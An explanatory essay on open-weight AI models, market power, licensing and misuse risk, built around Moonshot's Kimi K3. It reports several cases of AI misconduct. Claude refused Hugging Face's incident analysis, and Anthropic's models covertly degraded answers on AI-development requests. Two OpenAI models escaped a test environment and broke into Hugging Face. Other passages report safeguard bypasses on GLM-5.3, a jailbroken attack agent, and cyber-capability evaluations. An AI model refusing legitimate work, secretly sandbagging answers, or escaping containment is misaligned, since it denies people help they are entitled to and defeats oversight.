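# Open AI Models, the Distribution of Power and Digital Sovereignty

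## What open weights are and what democratizing AI can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The models behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed, meaning the companies keep the weights private and outsiders send in questions and get back answers. Other developers publish their weights, and the leading ones are mostly Chinese. Supporters think this prevents a few companies or states from controlling AI. Critics think it mainly gives dangerous capabilities to people who could not otherwise get them. Much of the argument is about "democratizing AI", a phrase with at least four meanings, and releasing a model's weights can democratize AI in some of these senses but not others.

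Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good running example. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). In the announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, a record for an open model at the time, and acknowledged that it trailed the best closed models of that month, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

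### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer uses the weights to multiply and add, layer by layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. This process is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Because the weights hold what the model has learned, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to them as most important for governance, ahead of access to code or data.

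Training is the search for good weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes it in unusual detail for a family of six models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). In pre-training, the stage that takes most of the computing, the model predicts the next token across web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Each prediction earns a penalty, which in the standard method is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 10% and 0.1 if it was 90%. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. For the largest K2-Horizon model, it did this over 15.1 trillion tokens, then over another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In post-training, the last stage, the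 model attempts tasks such as searching the web or using software tools, a checking program scores the outcome, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Fine-tuning is the same kind of training at a much smaller scale. Someone takes finished weights and trains them further on a modest set of examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters, until the model's behaviour changes. The low cost makes both useful and harmful changes easier. Özcan and colleagues point out that a user can fine-tune away the safeguards that the developer trained in.

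### What comes with the file

On the day of K3's release, the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that its weights fill 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, and the full set fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Moonshot cannot withdraw copies of K3 that people have already downloaded or replace them with a different version, as the owner of a closed model can. An organization that runs K3 on its own machines can fine-tune it and use it without sending prompts to another company. Users without suitable machines can choose among hosts. Willison counted seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though at first most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

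The download leaves out more than it includes. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts K3, lists the size of its training data, the collection method and the labelling all as "Undisclosed", so outsiders cannot check what the model learned from or rebuild it from scratch. Users also need their own computing power, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more AI chips to run the model. Moonshot provides no support with the download and licenses the model "as is", without warranty. The weights are also not a finished product. Nathan Lambert argues in *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that people now use AI as a system, in which the weights work together with tools such as search and with the software that connects the two. Closed developers build and tune all of these parts together, while an open model has to work with whatever tools and software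 its users have.

Sharma thinks dependence really lies in the next version, because a country that builds on someone else's model will want its successor, and the supplier can withhold it. Developers' past releases give her some support. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, traces how developers change their terms from one release to the next. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and published gpt-oss in 2025, while Meta went from its open-weight Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark. Moonshot has kept publishing its weights so far, although having the K3 weights gave no one a claim to their successor. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that the company unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot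 AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they were online by the 5th.

### Degrees of openness

Most models are closed, open-weight or fully open. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. They can download an open-weight model, though its developer may withhold everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. One current example is K2-Horizon, for which the K2 Team published the weights of all six models, 380 intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, the training logs and the code, including the programs that regenerate the data for the later stages. Researchers can rerun the training or look for the point at which a behaviour appeared. With K3 they can study only the finished model. However, K3 is stronger, and more than seven times the size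 of the largest K2-Horizon model. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, the developers report 76.5 for K3 and 65.3 for K2-Horizon.

There are also intermediate options, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, but they can fail quickly. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone leaked the weights to a public file-sharing network.

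In software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. Özcan and colleagues object that applying the label to AI models overstates their transparency, since most "open" releases leave out the data or part of the code. Willison credits Moonshot for avoiding this problem by using "open-weight" in its own materials.

The licence of a downloadable model can also restrict how people use it. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, with two conditions aimed at big companies. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Under the second condition, which involves more money, a company that sells access to language models as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any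 commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. This threshold counts the group's whole revenue, not just what it earns from K3, so every large cloud provider already exceeds it. Purely internal use is exempt, so a bank or a ministry that runs K3 for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing.

Such terms may be hard to enforce. Open licences usually rest on copyright, and RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it. Licence terms probably constrain a listed company with lawyers and a reputation, but they do very little to restrain a user whom the developer cannot identify.

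### Four senses of democratizing AI

When Seger, Ovadya and colleagues wrote *Democratising AI* (2023), Stability AI, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face all professed a commitment to democratizing AI but meant different things by it. The paper distinguishes four meanings: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and a wider say in governance. Researchers were no clearer about the term. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, among the papers it examined that use the word, 75% gave no goal for democratization and 59% did not explain how it would come about. The goals that papers did state were mainly about access.

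K3 does well on use, partly because its weights were released. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the announcement because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Few people will run it themselves, so most of the gain in use comes through these hosts. Seger and colleagues add that wide use is not always desirable. For instance, few people need a tool for discovering drugs, and a malicious user can use one to design toxins. A restricted group could run such a tool, and everyone could still have the medicines.

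Open weights make the clearest difference to development, because a closed service lets outsiders change a model only as far as its owner allows. One argument for opening up development is that a few labs with a narrow range of staff cannot know what everyone needs. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam besides the Vietnamese. A Vietnamese team can fine-tune K3 and sell the result, but it could not take part in making K3. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers around the world built over a year, with French government funding, to work in 46 languages. They also count grants of compute and training for new developers as ways of democratizing development. Releasing weights provides neither, so K3 lets more people adapt a frontier-class model without widening who can make one.

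Profit-sharing in their sense means spreading the value that accrues to the companies that build and control AI. This could be done through taxation or through the "Windfall Clause", a proposal under which AI firms would bind themselves to donate part of their profits once these passed a large threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Nothing in K3's release resembles this. Small hosts and companies that build products on K3 do keep what they earn, but the licence requires large hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Moonshot first, and Moonshot can use those talks to ask for a share of their revenue. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, which cites Reuters, the company was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was asking for up to 30% of what they would make from hosting the model, an arrangement that would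 only divide the money among technology companies.

The release of K3 also leaves governance unchanged. Governance here means who gets a say in whether and how people build, use and share AI, and Moonshot alone chose the design, date and terms of the release. Seger and colleagues rank this sense above the other three because, they argue, wide access is good only if the people it affects would want it, and sometimes they would not. Democracies restrict access to certain medicines, for example, and to laboratories that handle dangerous material. Wide access can therefore result from a democratic decision but cannot replace one. Aviv Ovadya, one of these researchers, later co-wrote *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), which sets out levels for judging how far an organization has handed its choices to a democratic process.

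The ranking is hard to fault logically, but it faces a practical difficulty that Seger and colleagues partly acknowledge. Legislatures decide for one country, while released weights are available worldwide the same day. Open consultations attract only people keen enough to take part. Seger and colleagues favour an assembly drawn by lot, which could in principle represent the whole world. Meta has tried near-global deliberation of this kind on other questions, but no such body has authority over the release of a model, so insisting that governance come first means relying, for now, on an institution that does not exist.

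### Releasing and withholding as unilateral acts

Mostaque defended Stability AI's releases by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control the most powerful technology in the world. Seger and colleagues observe that this leaves open who should decide whether to release a model. Stability AI was itself unelected. When a lab publishes weights, it exposes everyone to the consequences, including people who would have objected, and it cannot reverse the decision.

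Withholding a model is a unilateral decision too. Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model publicly available because it feared attackers would use it to find and exploit flaws in software. That may well have been wise, but a private company made the choice, and it also chose who would get access. People who would have benefited from the model had no more say in this than people who might be harmed by an open model have in its release.

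Both points are right, but withholding and releasing differ in two ways. First, a lab can reverse a decision to withhold, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, which it held back in 2019 and published nine months later, but it cannot recall published weights. Later release does not undo the months of exclusive use, however, which matter a good deal if the lab's lead is large. Second, withholding works only as long as every lab with a comparable model does it, so the lab most willing to release ends up deciding for the others. If ten labs have such models, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of deciding that release is acceptable, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real labs watch each other, so the figure is only an illustration. Özcan and colleagues saw something close to this in 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying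 a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, with few constraints. The benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the comparison is loose, but there was no common standard for judging whether that release was acceptable.

People disagree about how open weights affect the distribution of power, and four positions recur. Some hold that open weights disperse power, because no company or government can ration or switch off a model that others already have. Others argue that open weights spread danger, because criminals and hostile states can get the same file and nobody can recall it. Many governments see open models as a way to control the technology they rely on without building a frontier model from scratch. Sceptics of all three views argue that open weights change little, because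 power stays with whoever owns the compute and the capital.

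## The case that open weights disperse power

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The Trump administration was then reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but rejected the letter's claims about safety.

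The signatories' central economic claim is that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". With open weights, a start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep their data and their additions to the model, so no single provider can lock them in. The signatories also worry that a country relying on a few closed models is fragile, because each model is a single point of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

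Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes a more political case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or attack computer systems. But he objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and what research they can do. He calls this a "permissioned frontier" and contrasts it with the internet, where telecoms and computing companies had every reason to build a closed network but a few engineers kept the basic protocols open. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) makes a similar argument from the American constitution, that the country has relied on checks and balances because it could not count on good presidents, and that nobody should hold a monopoly on intelligence, however good their intentions.

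In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could be the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". Yeomen were small farmers who owned their land, while serfs worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. Alexander thinks an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, since people can use a closed model only as long as they follow the company's rules. He is still neutral on open weights. He expects governments to ban them after the first serious disaster, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough that supporters should get the chance to prove him wrong.

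All these versions share three premises. A few firms can set the prices, terms and permitted uses of a technology that everyone needs. A downloadable model of similar quality lets their customers leave. The threat of leaving limits what the firms can do, even if few customers act on it.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic gave critics an example of the first premise on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's original wording. Anthropic had added measures to make Claude less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pre-training software or designing AI chips. Users could see when a safeguard was triggered on sensitive questions about biology or cybersecurity.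 On AI development requests, Anthropic would make the answers worse by altering the prompt or adjusting the model, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the approach "shockingly hostile" (The Decoder, *Anthropic admits "wrong tradeoff" after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers*). Anthropic backed down within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement, in which Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic called choosing the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and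 apologized.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. In the revised *System Card* (2026), the company says it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argues that automatic enforcement avoids helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to a weaker Claude model and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to Claude receive a refusal with a stated reason by default.

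Konwinski's objection still applies after the reversal. He thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", and Anthropic still makes that decision. Nobody else can make it for an organization that runs K3 on its own machines. A customer that rents K3 from a host has less protection, because it must trust the host not to alter the model.

The dispute is weaker evidence that exit disciplines firms. Anthropic retreated after public complaint, more than a month before anyone could download K3, and the people it had restricted were frontier developers, who have the least use for a weaker substitute. An incident in July fits the exit argument better. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When Hugging Face investigated, Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated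 analysing an attack like launching one. Without needing anyone to change a policy, the company switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to work out how the intrusion had happened, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts.

### How a threat to leave limits prices

Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* borrows from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist behaves competitively if customers have a cheap and credible alternative. He argues that if the leading labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, many customers would move to open models, so the labs don't try. He compares open models to generic drugs, which push the price of an old medicine towards the cost of making it and leave drug companies to earn profits on newer ones. Alderson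 admits that the theory fits AI imperfectly, because it assumes that a new competitor can enter the market with almost no unrecoverable costs, whereas training a frontier model is extremely expensive.

A closed lab can charge a customer at most the price of the open alternative, plus the value to that customer of the closed model's extra quality, plus the cost of switching. Suppose an open model does a job for $30, the closed model's better work is worth $50 more, and switching would cost $10. The lab can then charge up to $90. If the extra quality is worth nothing for that job, the limit falls to $40. An open model can therefore limit prices tightly for routine work but hardly at all for the hardest tasks, where the same customer may have no alternative.

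Large customers' behavior broadly fits this. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting, describes two of them. AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year. It moves a task whenever it can do so without a clear loss of accuracy. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at an annual rate of $10 million. It now sends some requests from ordinary users to open models. Its chief technology officer thinks today's frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of its tasks, so each improvement in open models gives Tinder less reason to pay extra.

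But open models that come close to the frontier cost more than weaker ones. Before K3, Alderson put the usual price of a hosted open model at less than 10% of a frontier model's. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed an open model only two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a general capability index, at 30% of the price. The four highest-ranked models were closed and the next four were open.

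Closed labs have not matched these prices. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same base price as Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, more than three times what Moonshot charged for K3. It did cut by 75% the charge for rereading text the model had already processed, which makes long-running agents cheaper, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Competition from K3 may have contributed, but Anthropic could have had other reasons. Tunguz (2025) found earlier that even drastic price differences moved only part of the demand, and that closed providers kept their pricing power for critical work. The generic-drug comparison also fits Ball's account of the business, quoted by Willison (2026), in which a lab earns its margins while its model is at the frontier and sees them shrink once rivals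 catch up. The analyst Nick Patience goes further in *Patience on AI* (2026), arguing that open models can set the price for everyone without winning much of the market.

### How much of the market has moved

Estimates of open models' share vary widely. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund) reports that Chinese open models alone passed 50% of usage on the OpenRouter marketplace by July 2026. On Vercel's similar gateway for software developers, open models handled 56% of tokens in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2%, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The share is lower among companies but rising fast. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites a Databricks index in which open models went from 7.3% of companies' token traffic in July to 30.9% in November.

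The lowest figure comes from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo commissioned a survey of 400 people who control AI budgets at US companies, which found that open models' share had grown from 11% to 19% in a year. Vercel and Databricks signed the July letter and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so each figure suits its publisher's interests. The difference in customers probably matters more, because a developer on a gateway can switch models in minutes, while a large company may have contracts to honour and security reviews to repeat.

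Closed labs earn far more than the makers of open models. Companies spent $177 billion on AI in 2026, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received $122.7 billion of that, or 69%, up from 50% the year before. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, and closed ones about $0.70. The survey's growth rates imply that open models' 19% share is a share of tokens, and at those prices it brings in only about 4% of the money.

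A small share of revenue does not by itself refute the exit argument. Makers of generic drugs also earn little compared with the savings they create, and when an open model forces a rival to cut its price, the savings don't show up in the open model's own revenue. But the three largest labs increased their share of spending in the same year that open models nearly doubled their share of use. Even if exit limits what a lab can charge for routine tasks, it has not stopped the leading labs from growing richer relative to everyone else.

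Investors have bet heavily that this will continue. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. The same journalist warned in early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap open model could be an "extinction-level event" for funds that had staked everything on the frontier labs. Both labs have since released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenues. This precedent is a reason to distrust predictions that open models are about to wipe out the labs' profits, though it may not hold, because K3 is a closer competitor than DeepSeek's model was.

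Most of those who have switched from closed labs to open models are companies, which complicates Alexander's picture of free yeomen. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, recalls that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users and mostly freed developers. Open weights may do the same. A Tinder user, for example, owns no more of the AI when a request goes to an open model. Even among AI developers, only 10% in Menlo's survey trained models further for their own purposes, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners.

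### Who gained share among open models

Power could also spread or concentrate within the open market. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied this using Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They preferred downloads to OpenRouter's figures because OpenRouter has a limited set of users and models. Automated programs repeatedly download some old models, which distorts the raw counts, so the researchers counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads in total. For trends over time, they also excluded downloads of any model more than a year old.

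Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of open model downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal. The share of developers outside the top 20 had grown from about 20% to more than half, even when adapted models are credited to the developer of their base model. The share of companies of all kinds fell from 69% to 37%, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. The turning point was the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted to their own styles.

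The trend partly reversed in 2025, when the study's measures of concentration began to rise after falling for years. In the study's final year, Chinese developers overtook American ones, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8%, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alone took 14%. Menlo's survey suggests that use was also concentrated in 2026, at least among US companies, which spent 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese models and 61% on Moonshot's Kimi alone. But Tunguz reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Kimi and several others have taken turns gaining ground on OpenRouter, which suggests that no leader is secure.

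Supporters of open weights can fairly cite this study as evidence that publishing models let many more people take part. It is much weaker evidence about the most capable models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and K3 is about 7,000 times larger. Many popular downloads did narrow jobs such as classifying text or detecting objects in images. More than 22% of downloads in the final year came from groups that mainly compress and repackage other developers' models. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and the study's data do not show which.

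### Why companies release models and why they stop

Many of the letter's signatories would profit if models became cheap. A customer who pays less for a model can afford to run it more, which means buying more chips or renting more cloud capacity. Forlini points out that Nvidia gains from any widely available model, especially as OpenAI and Anthropic, both large customers, develop their own chips. Replit, which sells a coding service built on other companies' models, wants lower prices for its main input. Forlini suggests that OpenAI instead fears officials deciding which models a company may offer, after the government recently forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for a time.

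The argument can be right even if its supporters are self-interested, and their self-interest may make the supply of open models more reliable. A company that sells chips has a lasting reason to pay for free models, whereas one that releases them out of idealism may change its mind when money runs short. But the signatories are likely to support openness only as far as it serves their interests. They ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and several of them sell compute. Similarly, Platformer notes that Mark Zuckerberg's August proposals would keep export controls on advanced chips, which help Meta's open models compete with Chinese rivals. Academics also have a stake, because open models keep university research alive, and Artzi admits his own in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Companies that sell closed models, such as Anthropic,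 have an obvious interest in doubting the benefits of open ones.

A harder problem for the exit argument is that companies can stop releasing their weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026. Alderson saw the same tendency at Alibaba, which was offering some models first, or only, through its own service, and at Mistral, which had put conditions on commercial use. DeepSeek, by contrast, loosened its licence. Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. As that cost rises, so does the incentive to keep weights closed, because publishing them lets every host sell the result. Moonshot's attempt to claim a share of what K3's American hosts earn looks like a way to release a model without giving up that income.

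Supporters reasonably reply that earlier releases remain available and that many developers now publish weights, so customers can turn to another developer when one stops. Some companies also resume publishing. In October 2026, Meta released its closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Patience observes that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force through which to sell a model, so it gives up less than most companies by publishing one. But Meta kept the weights of the stronger model private. If other companies do the same, open weights will continue to limit prices for routine work, while frontier models remain under their owners' control. The threat of switching to old weights also weakens as closed models improve, so the argument depends on a steady supply of new releases. Alderson fears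 that a few American labs and one or two merged Chinese ones could end up controlling that supply.

Konwinski does not want to leave that supply to companies, but he rejects "openness at all costs" as a remedy. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute, paid for by governments, philanthropists and firms. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. Such a commons might keep independent science close to the frontier, but it would be much less likely to give AT&T or Tinder a replacement for the best closed model.

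## The case against spreading dangerous capability

Nobody can take back a released model, a fact that supporters of open weights value and that leads people who worry about misuse to object to release. Closed models have faulty safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around those in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once, which Moonshot cannot do for K3. At least one open developer has acted on this concern. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

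The second premise is that nobody can reliably monitor how people use released weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's coding agent do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect and disclose the campaign because it runs the model. In November 2026, researchers at Malbear Labs described an agent running on a DeepSeek model that had attacked a European telecoms provider for more than two weeks. They found it only because the operator had left its files exposed online (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). A company that hosts an open model can also monitor its customers, but a customer who dislikes this can move to another host or to private machines.

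Third, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained in, and Hugging Face already carries thousands of such versions, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

All of this is also true of harmless models, so the argument needs a fourth premise, that at some level of capability a few misusers could do mass harm. Suppose ten million people use a model and ten of them want to kill. If the model lets each of the ten kill two people, the benefits to everyone else may well outweigh the 20 deaths. If it lets each of them kill 100,000, a million people die, and the benefits are no larger than before.

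### Amodei's position on open weights

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website to critics who had accused the company of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or extreme repression. This threat exists whether or not anyone publishes model weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights can carry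 more of these risks than closed ones. But stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce the risks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and wants action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from another developer's model. He also wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. This testing would be mandatory, but weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it too has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.

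Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, found the statement ambiguous. He wrote that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei left readers to work out what should happen then. A test matters only if a developer can fail it, and the obvious consequence of failing is that the developer of an open model would not be allowed to publish its weights. Amodei's proposal is therefore much narrower than a ban on open models, but it could still stop the release of the strongest ones. Chip controls and limits on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although Amodei denies that protection from competition is his aim.

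### What tests of Kimi K3 found

Four days before Amodei's post, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main exercises.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into an attack. The stages range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

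In the other exercise, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

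The comparison has two caveats. First, the evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the practical gap for a criminal may be smaller than the scores suggest. Second, K3's overall cyber score, which the institutes use to compare models over time, is based on ExploitBench alone and so has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, found similar results. K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models but had no verified successes on the hardest set.

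These results were soon out of date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from late September, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April because of this ability, and less than six months later anyone could download a model with a comparable one. The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests, using techniques that failed against Claude, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast. Closed models have also advanced. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network that AISI had hardened and in which it had planted no route in for attackers.

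### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Neither side disputes that GLM-5.3 helps attackers, but they disagree about whether it helps defenders more. The July industry letter, whose signatories include Microsoft, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Nvidia, quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), adds that defenders must be able to inspect and run those models themselves when speed matters most. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July after Claude had refused much of the work. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

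This optimism is reasonable because a software company that finds a flaw can fix it for all its users, and attackers can't then use it against anyone who installs the fix. But defenders can find and fix flaws without everyone having the model. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models existed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the period before open models catch up as time to prepare. However, defenders outside the programme have to wait for others to protect them.

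Security fixes can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish repaired code before users receive the update, and an attacker can read it to work out what the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this for the research group Epoch AI. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each, though developing the experiment cost more than $100,000. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. No provider's safeguards intervened during the experiments.

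The same experiment also helped defenders in one way, because GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw in Firefox, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. The researchers make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, but they recommend that developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

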